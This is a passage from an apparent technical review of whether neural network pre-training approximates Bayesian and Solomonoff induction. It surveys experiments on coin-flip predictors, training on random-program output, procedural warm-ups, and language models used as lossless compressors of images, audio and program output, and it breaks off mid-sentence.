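Mikulik and colleagues also compared the LSTM's memory with that of an exact predictor, which for coin flips needs to store only the counts of heads and tails. They trained a second network to translate the LSTM's memory into the exact predictor's, and predictions from the translated memory agreed closely with the LSTM's own. Translation in the other direction was less reliable. They suspect that the LSTM stores more than the counts, so that heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave it in different states. The match between memories is weaker evidence than the match between predictions, because they could often translate the memory of an untrained network about as well.

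Genewein and colleagues made the problem harder by changing the coin's bias at unannounced moments. The predictor must then infer both when the bias last changed and what it is now. Exact prediction requires averaging over many ways of dividing the sequence into segments, which can be done efficiently only for certain rules about when changes occur. One such rule puts a change at the midpoint with probability 1/2, then treats each half the same way, repeatedly. The exact predictor for this rule is called Partition Tree Weighting. On sequences of 256 flips, the best training run of nearly every type of network came close to the exact predictor's loss; only the simplest recurrent network did slightly worse. With a second rule, every run of every type matched the exact predictor almost perfectly.

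Genewein and colleagues tested the trained networks on a third rule for the changes, to see whether they make the same mistakes as the exact predictor when its prior is wrong. This is a more telling test than a good match on familiar data, which could just mean that the networks predict well. The networks trained on the second rule did about as badly as the exact predictor for the second rule. Those trained on the midpoint rule were slightly more robust than Partition Tree Weighting, and the ones that had matched Partition Tree Weighting best seemed to be the least robust. This pattern is hard to explain unless the networks had learned the prior itself from their training data.

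In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) moved on to variable-order Markov sources, where the probability of the next bit depends on the last few bits, and the values of those bits determine how many of them matter. For example, if the last bit is 0, the probability might depend on that bit alone, but if it is 1, the bit before it might matter too. Each source can be described by a branching tree, and Context Tree Weighting computes the exact mixture over all trees up to a chosen depth, here 24. The researchers trained each network on 64 million sequences of 256 bits. Larger networks came closer to the exact predictor. The largest transformer matched it, and the largest LSTM was slightly worse. When plotted for an example sequence, the transformer's predictions overlap the exact ones.

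### Sequences longer than the training data

Grau-Moya and colleagues also tested the same networks on sequences of 1,024 bits, four times the training length. There the networks no longer matched Context Tree Weighting, which works equally well at any length. The LSTMs got somewhat worse, while the transformers failed badly.

The likely cause is how these transformers encode order. Each position in the input has its own fixed pattern of numbers, and training never included the patterns for positions beyond 256. Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, suggest that encoding the distance between symbols, rather than their absolute positions, might help. The switching-coin experiment gives some support to this. Genewein and colleagues used distances in their transformers, and when they trained on 256 flips and tested on up to 4,096, all their networks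 got worse but none collapsed. The two experiments used different data, though, so the encoding may not explain the difference.

The proof gives no reason to expect better predictions beyond the training length. Training reduces a divergence summed over sequences of that length, so a network could reach the exact minimum and still predict anything at all from step 257 onwards. Its predictions there depend on its design. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to treat a trained network as a general-purpose Bayesian reasoner, because two networks can approximate the same mixture equally well during training and behave completely differently on slightly longer sequences.

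### From coins to human text

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* extends the argument to language models. Web text, code and mathematics come from an enormous variety of processes, and we can think of each process as a task. A network that learns to predict all of it is then an approximate Bayesian mixture over those processes. The review concludes that pre-training on varied human data yields a predictor whose prior is "highly biased but approximately universal". The bias is welcome, since it favours the kinds of pattern that people care about. (Grau-Moya and colleagues also tried the more literal route of training on the output of random programs.)

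This inference needs more than the coin experiments did:

- **Realizability.** Some setting of the weights must represent the mixture. For a mixture over all programs, no setting does. A transformer has a fixed context window and performs a limited amount of computation per symbol.
- **Convergence.** Training must find good weights. Grau-Moya and colleagues call this assumption and the previous one "unrealistic" for their own attempt to learn Solomonoff's prior.
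- **Enough data.** On a finite training set, the loss is lowest for a predictor that has memorised the set, giving each training sequence its observed frequency and every other sequence zero. The proof recommends the mixture only if the sample is large enough to stand in for the task distribution. With coins, a computer can generate fresh sequences for as long as training lasts.
- **Coverage.** The new task must have had some probability in training. Bayes' rule never revives a hypothesis that started at zero.
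- **Diversity.** For the prior to be roughly universal, the data must come from a very wide range of processes. The review relies here on a theorem of Grau-Moya and colleagues, which says that a skewed distribution over programs still gives a universal prior so long as every finite program keeps some probability. Human writing does not meet that requirement, as the review concedes.

Coverage is especially hard to check, because nobody knows how to define a task in web text. When a language model handles a task that looks new, its training data may have contained similar tasks, or its architecture may have helped it generalise beyond the tasks it was trained on. The review leaves open which of these is happening. It also reports departures from Bayesian behaviour in real language models, which it attributes to the approximation gap.

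The argument therefore gives much stronger support for calling the network's predictions Bayesian than for calling them universal. The proof shows that training favours predicting with a mixture of the processes that produced the data. The claim that those processes come close to covering all computable ones is separate, and none of the tests against exact predictors provides evidence for or against it.

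### Two candidates for the inductor

"Pre-training approximates Solomonoff induction" can mean two different things. Perhaps the trained model is the inductor, and the text in its context window is the history from which it predicts. Or perhaps the training run is the inductor, and the history is the whole corpus. Young and Witbrock separate these possibilities in a list of four hypotheses:

1. We can model transformers as approximations of Solomonoff induction.
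2. They approximate it more closely than other methods of sequence prediction do.
3. They do so at test time specifically, once training is over.
4. Gradient descent approximates Solomonoff induction during training, and does so better than other training schemes.

Under the third hypothesis, the inductor is the trained model, and under the fourth it is the training run. Someone could accept either and reject the other. The failure on long sequences counts against the second hypothesis, at least for the transformers that Grau-Moya and colleagues trained, since LSTMs did better on such sequences.

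### The trained model as inductor

The tests against exact predictors all measure the trained model, because the researchers froze its weights before testing. Viewing the trained model as a Bayesian mixture over tasks explains in-context learning. If a task has probability ψ(τ) in the training mix, the mixture's total extra loss on it, compared with a predictor that knew the task from the start, is at most log₂(1/ψ(τ)) bits. Identifying a task that makes up a thousandth of the mix from context therefore adds at most about 10 bits of loss. This bound is the same whether the shortest program for the task is 50 bits long or 50,000, because the network learned that program during pre-training.

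According to the review, some prompt will steer an exact mixture predictor to any task that had nonzero probability in training. In the coin example, a prompt of 70 heads and 30 tails makes its predictions nearly match those for a coin with a known bias of 0.7. No prompt can do this for a task outside the training mix. Usually, no prompt can keep the predictor permanently split between two tasks either, because more evidence tends to concentrate the weight on one of them.

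Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, reach a similar view through compression. Wan's coding scheme, in which sender and receiver retrain identical networks after every word-piece, has a counterpart inside a single context window. The weights stay fixed and the activations do the updating. The total next-symbol loss on a dataset is again a code length, and training over many datasets D₁, D₂ and so on minimises the sum of these lengths:

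Σ (code length of Dᵢ, using learner T) ≥ Σ K(Dᵢ | T)

T is the learning procedure that the weights carry out. The left side is small only if T predicts well after a few examples, and Elmoznino and colleagues argue that this favours procedures that fit simple models to the data. The right side is the conditional complexity of each dataset given the learner, so T takes the place of the earlier tasks in K(y|x). Training must use many datasets because the learner could memorise a single one. Elmoznino and colleagues also find that existing in-context learners can underfit and fail on new kinds of task, so a low code length on the training tasks does not guarantee a low code length on other tasks.

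Young and Witbrock doubt that the mixture inside a transformer includes all programs. They cite experiments by Delétang and colleagues in which transformers generalised well on tasks that need only a fixed amount of memory, and less well on tasks that need more. A transformer might therefore be closer to a mixture over finite-state machines, which have a fixed number of internal states, than to a mixture over Turing machines. Such a predictor would still transfer between tasks if a finite-state machine can express what the tasks share.

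### The training run as inductor

The proof about mixtures assumes fixed weights, so it doesn't cover the aerodynamic network from the beginning, whose weights changed during fine-tuning. To explain why pre-training helped this network, we have to treat the training run itself as the inductor. The 30,000 earlier simulations are then the history x, the few dozen from the new wing are the continuation y, and fine-tuning continues the same induction. Joint training on pooled data can be treated the same way.

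The evidence that training itself works like Bayesian updating is much weaker than the evidence that the trained network makes Bayesian predictions. The review says that the meta-learning theory describes only the final network and makes no predictions about the course of training. Young and Witbrock offer an analogy based on the "lottery ticket" hypothesis, according to which a randomly initialised network already contains small subnetworks that would perform well if trained alone. Gradient descent might find and strengthen the useful ones, much as Bayes' rule shifts weight to the programs that fit the data. But the analogy doesn't show that gradient descent strengthens subnetworks in the proportions Bayes' rule requires, or that it starts by favouring the ones with short descriptions.

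In-context learning is the kind of transfer with the best theory behind it, but the savings in the wing study came from fine-tuning. The proof about mixtures therefore doesn't by itself explain why fine-tuning needs so few samples.

### Training as the choice of a machine

Wan and Mei (2025) argue in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* that training instead supplies the prior, and the trained model then does the induction. They build a program that prints a text x from the model's weights, an arithmetic code for x and the number of decoding steps, and that also contains a random seed for continuing the text. Summing 2^(−program length) over all seeds gives M̄(x), which cannot exceed the universal prior M(x) because M(x) sums over all programs, including these. A lower loss on x means a shorter code and a larger M̄(x). Wan and Mei conclude that training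 brings M̄ closer to M, and that the model's next-word predictions approximate Solomonoff's.

Wan and Mei leave the length of the weights out of the total by moving the weights into the universal machine, since they are the same for every x. A model with three billion weights of 16 bits each takes 48 billion bits to write down, so the new machine differs from an ordinary one by up to that amount. This is a problem because any computable predictor could be built into a machine in the same way, including one that gives every symbol equal probability, and it too would satisfy M̄ ≤ M. Sterkenburg objects to this kind of rigged machine. The derivation shows that predictions from M̄ agree with the model's own, but M̄ was built from the model. Wan and Mei give no bound on the distance between M̄ and M, which is what matters here. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff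 Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the identification of language models with Solomonoff induction altogether.

Wan and Mei's experiment doesn't settle the matter. They filled prompts with either the examples on which the model was least confident of the right answer or those on which it was most confident. The least-confident examples gave higher accuracy in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, by 0.1 to 13.5 percentage points. But under almost any theory of learning, a learner gains little from examples it already gets right, and Wan and Mei report no comparison with randomly chosen examples.

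Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, offers a more careful way to treat training as the choice of a machine. Young starts from the fact that Solomonoff's predictor continues one sequence, while a training corpus is a collection of separate documents. Joining the documents into one string adds information that the collection didn't have, namely their order. If we joined them alphabetically, for example, the predictor would learn to expect alphabetical order.

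Young's alternative puts a prior over whole distributions. Each universal machine U defines its own Solomonoff prior P_U over documents, and a hyperprior H gives every machine a weight:

P(x) = Σ H(U) P_U(x), summed over the universal machines

After the predictor has seen documents x₁, …, xₙ, the weight of each machine U is proportional to H(U) × P_U(x₁) × … × P_U(xₙ). The order of the documents does not affect this product. Machines on which the documents have short programs gain weight, and the predictor uses the new weights to predict the next document.

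The twelve tasks from earlier show how this produces transfer, if we treat the data from each task as one document and consider just two machines. On a plain machine, each task needs a 1,050-bit program. On a second machine with the shared 1,000-bit component built in, each task needs only 50 bits, but the hyperprior gives this machine a weight of about 2^(−1,000) because specifying it takes 1,000 bits. After the first task, both machines have a weight of 2^(−1,050). The second task then takes about 51 bits to encode, after which the second machine's weight is 2^1,000 times the plain machine's. The total for all twelve tasks is about 1,600 bits, the same as for the single joint program.

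In general, however many documents a corpus contains, the predictor's total loss exceeds that of the machine U that matches the true source by less than −log₂ H(U). Wan and Mei left out the information needed to build knowledge into the machine. Young's bound includes it, counted once for the whole corpus. The same model then covers both kinds of transfer. Pre-training and fine-tuning shift weight between machines, and in-context learning is ordinary Solomonoff induction within one document.

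Young also proves that the hierarchy adds no predictive power on single sequences, because every hierarchical predictor is identical to an ordinary Solomonoff predictor on some universal machine, and vice versa. The hierarchy is useful because it clearly describes what training would ideally do. However, this ideal is uncomputable, and the proofs don't connect it to gradient descent, which is sensitive to the order of the data, unlike Young's predictor.

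Young cites a 2024 study by Zhao and colleagues, on how to pack several documents into one training sequence, as possible evidence. Models did better when the researchers prevented them from looking back across document boundaries, as the hierarchical version would suggest. But an ideal predictor would lose at most a few tens of bits to an unrelated document in its history. If real models lose enough to measure, the more likely reason is that they are bad at ignoring irrelevant text.

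## Does training on the output of random programs help with other tasks?

Training on the output of random programs helps with other tasks, but the gain is small when the programs are chosen by coin tosses alone, and much larger when the selection favours programs with learnable output. These experiments are the most direct test of the Solomonoff account, because the training data come from an approximation of the universal prior. If a network has never seen text or music, similar examples in its training data can't explain its predictions about them.

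This kind of training would barely help the ideal predictor. The data come from a short sampling program fed with coin tosses, and coin tosses carry no information about, say, Wikipedia. By the chain rule, the data can then shorten the description of Wikipedia by little more than the length of the sampling program. Unlike the ideal predictor, which starts with the universal prior, a network has to acquire it. These experiments therefore test whether training brings a network closer to the ideal, not whether the ideal predictor transfers knowledge between tasks.

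### Sampling programs

Feeding coin tosses to a universal machine yields samples from the universal prior, but some programs never stop. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore limit programs to L bits, s steps and n output symbols:

M₍s,L,n₎(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), summed over the programs p of at most L bits that print x, or something beginning with x, within s steps

This applies to strings x of up to n symbols, and it approaches M(x) as the three limits grow.

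Their machine runs BrainPhoque, a language with seven instructions. Two move a pointer along a row of memory cells, two raise or lower the number in the current cell, two are brackets that mark the start and end of a loop, and one prints the current number. Each program is limited to 1,000 steps, 200 memory cells and 256 printed symbols. The sampler picks an instruction only when the machine reaches it, so the step limit also caps the program's length. It skips unmatched brackets, so every program is valid. The training loss covers only the symbols a program printed, so programs that print nothing don't affect it.

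### Choosing programs unevenly

Most random programs are dull. Only about one in 5,000 printed anything but a simple regular pattern. It would be more efficient to favour promising programs, and Grau-Moya and colleagues' theorem on skewed distributions allows this. Let Q(p) be the probability that the sampled instructions begin with p. The new prior is

M^Q(x) = Σ Q(p), summed over the minimal programs p whose output begins with x

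M^Q is still a universal prior if Q is a computable probability distribution over infinite instruction sequences, every finite program has nonzero probability under Q, and a program's probability shrinks to zero as it gets longer. The proof uses an arithmetic decoder to turn fair coin tosses into programs distributed according to Q. Feeding the decoder's output into the original machine gives a new universal machine, whose ordinary universal prior is M^Q.

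Q must be a proper distribution. If we instead weight programs by 4^(−length), some probability is lost with every bit. On a sequence of fair coin tosses, the resulting predictor gives the next bit a probability below 1/3 infinitely often.

To find a better Q, Grau-Moya and colleagues took the programs with interesting outputs and fitted a simple model in which each instruction depends on the previous two. The share of interesting outputs rose from 0.02% to 2.5%, which they give as a 137-fold improvement. The model almost never puts "raise" next to "lower", since the two cancel out, and it prints about twice as often. However, they had no time to retrain their networks, so their published results come from networks trained on the uniform sample.

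The theorem doesn't guarantee that the predictor learns every program quickly. If Q gives a program very low probability, that program is very long on the new machine, so the predictor can need a lot of data to learn it. A sampler could put all but a millionth of its probability on programs that print 0101… and still satisfy the theorem.

### Small gains from uniform sampling

Grau-Moya and colleagues trained five designs in three sizes each: plain recurrent networks, recurrent networks with a stack memory, recurrent networks with a tape memory, LSTMs and transformers. The largest transformer had six layers and a width of 256, which is tiny by current standards. Larger networks were better at predicting fresh output from the same sampler. All of them had a lower loss than an upper bound on the ideal predictor's loss, but the bound is loose, so this doesn't show how close they came to the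 ideal.

Grau-Moya and colleagues then tested the networks on 15 tasks from the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks problems by the kind of memory a machine needs to solve them. For example, checking whether a string has an even number of b's needs only a fixed amount of memory, while reversing a string needs a stack. Transformers transferred best to these tasks, with what the researchers call "a small increase in accuracy". LSTMs did best on the variable-order Markov sources used in the tests against exact predictors.

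The only baseline in these transfer tests was a predictor that guesses uniformly at random. A network could beat it just by learning that symbols which have been common so far will probably stay common. The results therefore show some transfer, but they don't show that the networks learned anything specific to programs.

### Passing noise through random networks

Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, replaced the random programs with LSTMs whose weights are random. The procedure is as follows:

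1. Fill a buffer with sequences of 512 characters. Half are random noise, and half repeat a single character.
2. Create an LSTM with random weights.
3. Feed it some sequences from the buffer, and replace them with the sequences it generates in response.
4. Reset a few sequences to fresh noise or repetition, train a transformer on a random batch from the buffer, and go back to step 2.

A sequence that stays in the buffer passes through one random network after another and can gain structure each time. Bloem proves that, for a suitable class of networks, n + 2 passes are enough to produce anything a universal machine can print in n steps. The guaranteed probability of producing it shrinks exponentially with n, so the proof doesn't extend to the full universal prior. Bloem concedes that calling the practical method universal is a slight overstatement.

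After about 20 million synthetic sequences, Bloem tested the transformers on real and artificial data without further training. The baseline was a Markov model, fitted to the same context, that predicts each character from at most the previous five. The transformers did substantially better than the baseline on English and German text and on program code, and larger transformers did better than smaller ones. They did worse than the baseline on most of the artificial sources. One of these repeatedly prints six random bits followed by the same bits in reverse, so a perfect predictor would average 0.5 bits per character, but the transformers failed to solve it. A program of a few lines can generate this source, so a good approximation of Solomonoff induction should learn it quickly.

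Bloem also fine-tuned a pre-trained transformer on Wikipedia text and on the Linux source code. It reached roughly the same final loss as a network trained from scratch, with about a million fewer training sequences. Bloem excludes the 20 million synthetic sequences used in pre-training from this comparison, arguing that one pre-trained network can serve many tasks. But a million sequences of 512 characters is about five times the length of the Wikipedia file. Pre-training therefore reduced the number of passes over the same text, and the experiment doesn't show that it reduced the amount of distinct text the network needed.

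The fine-tuning test lacks both a baseline network pre-trained on 20 million sequences of some other real data and one pre-trained on synthetic data with the structure removed. Bloem did compare sources in the tests without fine-tuning, including Grau-Moya and colleagues' universal machine with its limits raised up to 250-fold. The LSTM source did better. Bloem suggests this may be because graphics processors run LSTMs efficiently, fitting more computation into the same time, or because random LSTMs are naturally biased towards patterns that resemble text.

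### Learning which programs to run

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network, the generator, to write the programs in a language much like BrainPhoque. A universal machine runs them, and a learner network trains to predict the output. Both networks start from random weights.

Cowsik and colleagues compute how each of the generator's outputs would change the learner's weights, and reward the generator more the more closely this change matches the direction in which the weights have moved over the second half of training so far. Output that the learner has already mastered would hardly change the weights, and pure noise would change them in unrelated directions. Rewarding output just for being hard to predict would favor random bytes, which are the hardest to predict.

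They tested learners with a million parameters on real data that neither network had trained on. The table gives the loss in bits per byte, where uniform guessing scores 8. The middle column shows the results when they shuffled the generator's rewards among its programs.

| Test data | Uniformly random programs | Self-play with shuffled rewards | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 7.75 | 5.96 | 5.34 |
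| C source code | 7.92 | 4.79 | 4.16 |
| Melodies | 7.09 | 3.26 | 2.20 |
| Small photographs | 7.83 | 7.14 | 5.96 |
| Human DNA | 3.02 | 2.50 | 2.29 |

With uniformly random programs, the learner barely beat guessing on text. On DNA it did no better than guessing uniformly among the data's eight symbols, which scores 3 bits. The most literal approximation of the universal prior was the least useful training data, even though all three columns use the same machine and instructions. A universal prior eventually covers everything, but a small network may never train long enough to benefit. Among 164 million uniformly random programs, Cowsik and colleagues found none that printed a Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic sequence. With self-play, all four had appeared by round 512, after roughly half a million programs.

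The results in the middle column complicate their explanation. About three quarters of the improvement on text remains when the rewards are shuffled, so most of it doesn't depend on rewarding the right programs. Cowsik and colleagues stress how much worse the shuffled version is, but don't explain why it still does so well. Repeatedly retraining the generator on its own earlier programs may be part of the reason.

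Training on strings from random grammars worked better than self-play for text and code, but worse for images, music and speech. Self-play also produced in-context learning. Given enough examples in its input, the learner reversed strings and looked up items in a list with nearly perfect accuracy, and it learned to add two bytes. A learner trained on uniformly random programs showed little sign of in-context learning.

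The final experiment used self-play as a starting point for training on real data. The largest network, with 24.4 million parameters, converged on sound recordings after 320 million tokens with self-play and 496 million without it. On photographs, it converged after 421 million tokens instead of 588 million. Each dataset has only about 150 million tokens, so most of the tokens saved were again repeats of data the network had already seen. By the end of training, the difference in loss had narrowed considerably. The self-play budget was 34 billion tokens, about 200 times the saving on either dataset, so self-play reduces total training only if many later tasks start from the same network.

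### Procedural warm-ups for language models

Other researchers choose a few simple algorithms by hand and train a language model on their output before training it on any text. *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) used tasks such as sorting a list or removing duplicates from it. Procedural data equal to 0.1 to 0.3% of the main training data was enough to improve models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. With this initial training, smaller models needed 55% of the original web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics problems to reach the same loss as without it.

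A warm-up on 2.1 million procedural tokens reduced the amount of web text needed by nearly 300 million tokens. The ideal predictor could not gain nearly this much from a sorting algorithm, because the algorithm takes only a few lines to write down. The warm-up must therefore be giving the model something the ideal predictor already has, such as an efficient way to find and copy earlier symbols.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) supports this reading. The researchers warmed up models of 500 million to 7 billion parameters, mostly on strings of interleaved brackets. At 3 billion parameters, the warm-up saved at least 21 billion tokens of later training. Across three model sizes, it raised average scores on ten benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.4 points, whereas the same number of extra steps on ordinary text changed them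 by between −0.2 and +0.4. The researchers found no consistent evidence for the earlier suggestion that brackets teach a model something like grammar. Only the warm-ups that improved retrieval from far back in the text raised benchmark scores. Most of their configurations are single training runs, so the smaller differences could be noise.

These results show that training on a simple algorithm can help with text, but they don't show that the algorithms need to be varied. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) cites an even narrower case from computer vision, where networks pre-trained on altered copies of a single fractal image performed as well after fine-tuning as networks pre-trained on ImageNet.

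### Data or architecture?

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, argue that program-generated data cannot fully explain such transfer. (Hutter also worked on the BrainPhoque experiments.) Training on this data does not determine a network's predictions on English text, because the network never trained on any. The same is true of sequences beyond the training length. This follows from the No Free Lunch theorems and holds even if the data come from the exact universal prior. Something other than the data, such as the architecture or the training method, must favour one way of extending the predictions over another.

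Grau-Moya and colleagues' results fit this objection. Their transformers and LSTMs trained on output from the same sampler, yet each did best on a different kind of new task. The transformers also failed on longer sequences, which the LSTMs handled better. But the data matter too. Cowsik and colleagues kept the architecture fixed, and changing the programs took the model's predictions from near-guessing to useful.

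Researchers need to vary the data and the architecture independently to separate their effects. They also need to rule out simpler causes, such as extra training steps or better-scaled initial weights. Each study ran some of these controls.

| Control | Who ran it |
|---|---|
| Different synthetic data, same architecture | Bloem; Cowsik and colleagues; Jiang and colleagues; Yamaguchi and colleagues |
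| Same data, different architectures | Grau-Moya and colleagues |
| Same symbols in shuffled order | Jiang and colleagues |
| Pre-trained weights shuffled within each layer | Jiang and colleagues |
| Same number of extra steps on ordinary text | Yamaguchi and colleagues |

Jiang and colleagues ran both shuffling controls on two-layer networks learning small algorithmic tasks. Shuffling the sequences removed the benefit entirely, and shuffling the weights removed most of it. The benefit therefore depends on the order of the symbols and on how the weights are arranged, not just on the weights' overall scale. But these controls can't show whether a different architecture would have learned the same thing from the same sequences.

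None of the five studies varied both the architecture and the training data in its transfer tests. A fuller experiment would train transformers and LSTMs on uniformly random programs, on self-play programs and on shuffled versions of both, then test every combination on the same real data. If self-play programs helped both architectures by similar amounts, the data would explain most of the benefit. If they helped only transformers, the explanation would have to include the biases transformers have before training.

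## Do models trained on text predict unfamiliar kinds of data well?

Bloem and Cowsik and colleagues trained networks on synthetic data and tested them on text. Other researchers have done the reverse, taking models trained on text and testing them on pixels, sound or the output of random programs. If pre-training on text produces a general predictor, it should adapt quickly to such data. Large models do adapt, though less well in newer tests than in the first ones, and small models hardly adapt.

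### Pixels and sound

In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used arithmetic coding to turn language models into file compressors. Their largest model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion weights and learned from websites, books and code. They tested it on a gigabyte of greyscale image patches and a gigabyte of recorded speech, both cut into 2,048-byte pieces. The model started afresh on each piece, so it could learn about pictures only in context.

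The table gives compressed size as a percentage of the original. The last column adds the size of the model to the compressed images.

| Compressor | Images | Speech | Random bytes | Images plus model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LZMA2 (general-purpose) | 57.9 | 29.9 | 100.0 | 57.9 |
| PNG (for images) | 58.5 | 32.2 | 100.0 | 58.5 |
| FLAC (for audio) | 61.9 | 30.9 | 107.8 | 61.9 |
| 3.2M-weight transformer, Wikipedia only | 215.8 | 228.2 | 224.0 | 216.5 |
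| Chinchilla 1B | 62.2 | 24.9 | 108.8 | 262.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 53.4 | 23.1 | 103.2 | 1,453.4 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 48.0 | 21.0 | 100.8 | 14,048.0 |

Chinchilla 70B beat PNG on images and FLAC on speech, although it could process only 2,048 bytes at a time and those formats could use the whole file. (The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla than the results table does, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech.) However, PNG and FLAC were not hard to beat on this data, since LZMA2, which isn't designed for images or sound, also did slightly better than PNG on images and FLAC on speech.

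The column for random bytes helps explain the difference between large and small models. A predictor that gave each of the 256 byte values the same probability would score 100% on any data. Chinchilla 70B came within a percentage point of that on random bytes, so it must stop predicting text soon after each piece begins. The small transformer kept predicting Wikipedia-like text whatever the input was. It more than doubled the size of the random bytes and did about as badly on images and speech.

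### Counting the model

The result reverses when the model's size is included. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla 70B takes up 140 gigabytes, so a sender who includes the model transmits about 140 times as much data as the original images contain. Compared with PNG, the model saves about 0.105 gigabytes per gigabyte of images, so it would need to compress about 1,300 gigabytes of images before the savings matched the size of its weights.

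Whether the weights should count depends on whether the question is about compression or transfer. Someone who receives the compressed file cannot open it without the model, so compression has to be judged by the last column. Transfer corresponds to the conditional complexity K(y|x), which takes the earlier data as given, so the matching figure for a network leaves out the weights which that data produced. By that measure Chinchilla did transfer something from text to images, since the same network with frozen random weights could not have got much below 100%.

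### Small models trained on one kind of data

Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, looked for models small enough to beat standard compressors even when the compressed size includes the models' weights. They trained transformers of up to about 20 million weights on 165 gigabytes of text, images, audio or mixtures of these, then compressed a gigabyte of each kind from sources outside the training data. The models did well on the kinds of data they had trained on. The best audio model compressed its data to 48.7% of the original size, against 53.8% for FLAC, and the best text model reached 21.7%, against 28.6% for LZMA2. The best image model reached 28.5%, which was better than PNG at 42.6% but worse than the newer JPEG-XL at 26.0%.

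The models did not beat the standard compressors on kinds of data missing from the training set. Mixing kinds of data did not produce transfer between them either. A model trained on 33 gigabytes of text alone compressed text better than one trained on 82.5 gigabytes of text plus 82.5 gigabytes of images or audio. The ideal predictor would have gained from the extra text and lost hardly any accuracy to the irrelevant images or audio, but a network with 20 million weights has to divide them between the two kinds of data.

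Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues suggest that small models and very large ones may differ qualitatively. This is plausible, but Chinchilla differs from their models in its training data as well as its size. Chinchilla learned from code and a broad range of websites, while their models' text came mainly from Wikipedia, with patents, books and scientific papers making up most of the rest. Nobody has trained a 20-million-weight model and a 70-billion-weight model on the same text and compared them on images.

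### Sound at full quality

The early success with audio has not held up well. Long, Novack and Donahue (2026), in *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio*, point out that previous tests used 8-bit sound, whereas a CD stores 16 bits per sample and studios often use 24. They tested the text-trained Llama 2 7B on 1,000 short random excerpts from each of several collections, and compared it with FLAC and with 90-million-weight transformers they had trained on audio. Sizes are again percentages of the original, excluding the models' weights.

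| Recordings | FLAC | Llama 2 7B, trained on text | 90M transformer, trained on audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits, 8-bit | 105 | 56 | 48 |
| Beethoven sonatas, 8-bit | 59 | 75 | 13 |
| LibriSpeech, 16-bit | 57 | 61 | 47 |
| Commercial music, 16-bit | 57 | 79 | 54 |
| Commercial music, 24-bit | 61 | 93 | 68 |

Llama 2 beat FLAC only on the spoken digits, which FLAC made larger. It lost on LibriSpeech when the audio was 16-bit, although the same model had easily beaten FLAC on that collection in Delétang and colleagues' test, compressing the speech to 23.1% of its original size. At 16 bits, each sample takes two bytes, which the model receives as meaningless text, so it has to infer from a short excerpt which bytes carry the signal and which are close to noise. The transformers trained on audio had about a seventy-fifth as many weights as Llama 2 but did better on every collection.

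*LUMI* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses frozen language models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families to compress images. It trains a small network to turn each pixel's brightness and colour channel into the kind of vector the language model uses internally, instead of writing pixel values as text as earlier work did. It also trains position codes, a short prefix and an output layer with one entry for each of the 256 possible values. With this interface, the models reach competitive compression on photographs, medical scans and satellite images. But the interface is trained on images, so the method is closer to fine-tuning than to predicting unfamiliar data. Measuring how much the training on text contributed would require a comparison with the same interface attached to a frozen network with random weights.

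### GPT-2 on the output of random programs

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* argues that good compression is consistent with Solomonoff induction but does not show that a model approximates it. Testing a model on samples from the universal prior is more direct, because the Solomonoff predictor has the lowest possible expected loss on them.

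In 2025 Cole Wyeth, a theoretical computer scientist, ran such a test on the GPT-2 models, which OpenAI had trained on web text. Wyeth adapted the sampler of Grau-Moya and colleagues to print only 0s and 1s and drew 10,000 sequences from it. The models received each sequence as digits separated by commas. Wyeth ignored the probability the models gave to anything other than 0 or 1 and rescaled the probabilities of those two digits to sum to 1.

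The main baselines were a transformer trained on the sampler's own output and Markov models fitted to 10,000 further samples. The transformer was trained for only 52,000 steps, about a tenth as long as Grau-Moya and colleagues had trained theirs. This specially trained transformer had the lowest total loss, but not by much. Every GPT-2 model beat the Markov models by a wide margin, and giving the Markov models a longer memory barely helped.

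Larger GPT-2 models did not consistently outperform smaller ones. Wyeth suggests that larger models are more strongly biased towards text, which hurts their predictions here. They seemed to do slightly better on long sequences, which would make sense if they adapt more slowly to such data but eventually predict it better. Most of the sequences were short, so the total loss depends mainly on the first few bits, before a larger model would have had time to adapt.

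The test could have produced evidence against the Solomonoff account and didn't, but it was an easy test. If complex outputs were as rare as in Grau-Moya and colleagues' sample (one in 5,000), about two of the 10,000 sequences had more than a simple regular pattern. A model could do well on nearly all the others by finding a repeated block and copying it, and any model of text learns to copy. Wyeth did not include a baseline that only looks for repetitions, and considers it unclear whether language models approximate Solomonoff induction or do something else that happens to work on these samples.

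### How many bits a new task needs

Another way to measure transfer is to ask how much information a model still needs before it can do a task. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, a paper from the 2026 ICML conference, defines the complexity of a task T at score δ, given a model's weights θ, as

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : program P, with access to θ, scores at least δ on T }

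Leaving out θ gives C(T_δ), the complexity of the task without a model. The difference between the two complexities is the information the model contains about the task.

This is close to K(y) − K(y|x), except that the program has to reach a score instead of reproducing a string exactly, and the weights replace the earlier data. Rerunning the training on the same data would produce the weights, so the complexity of the task given the data is at most C(T_δ | θ) plus the length of the training recipe. A short program that reaches the score using the trained model therefore also puts an upper limit on the task's complexity given the data, which is the quantity used in the theory of transfer.

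The researchers searched for short programs in three ways:

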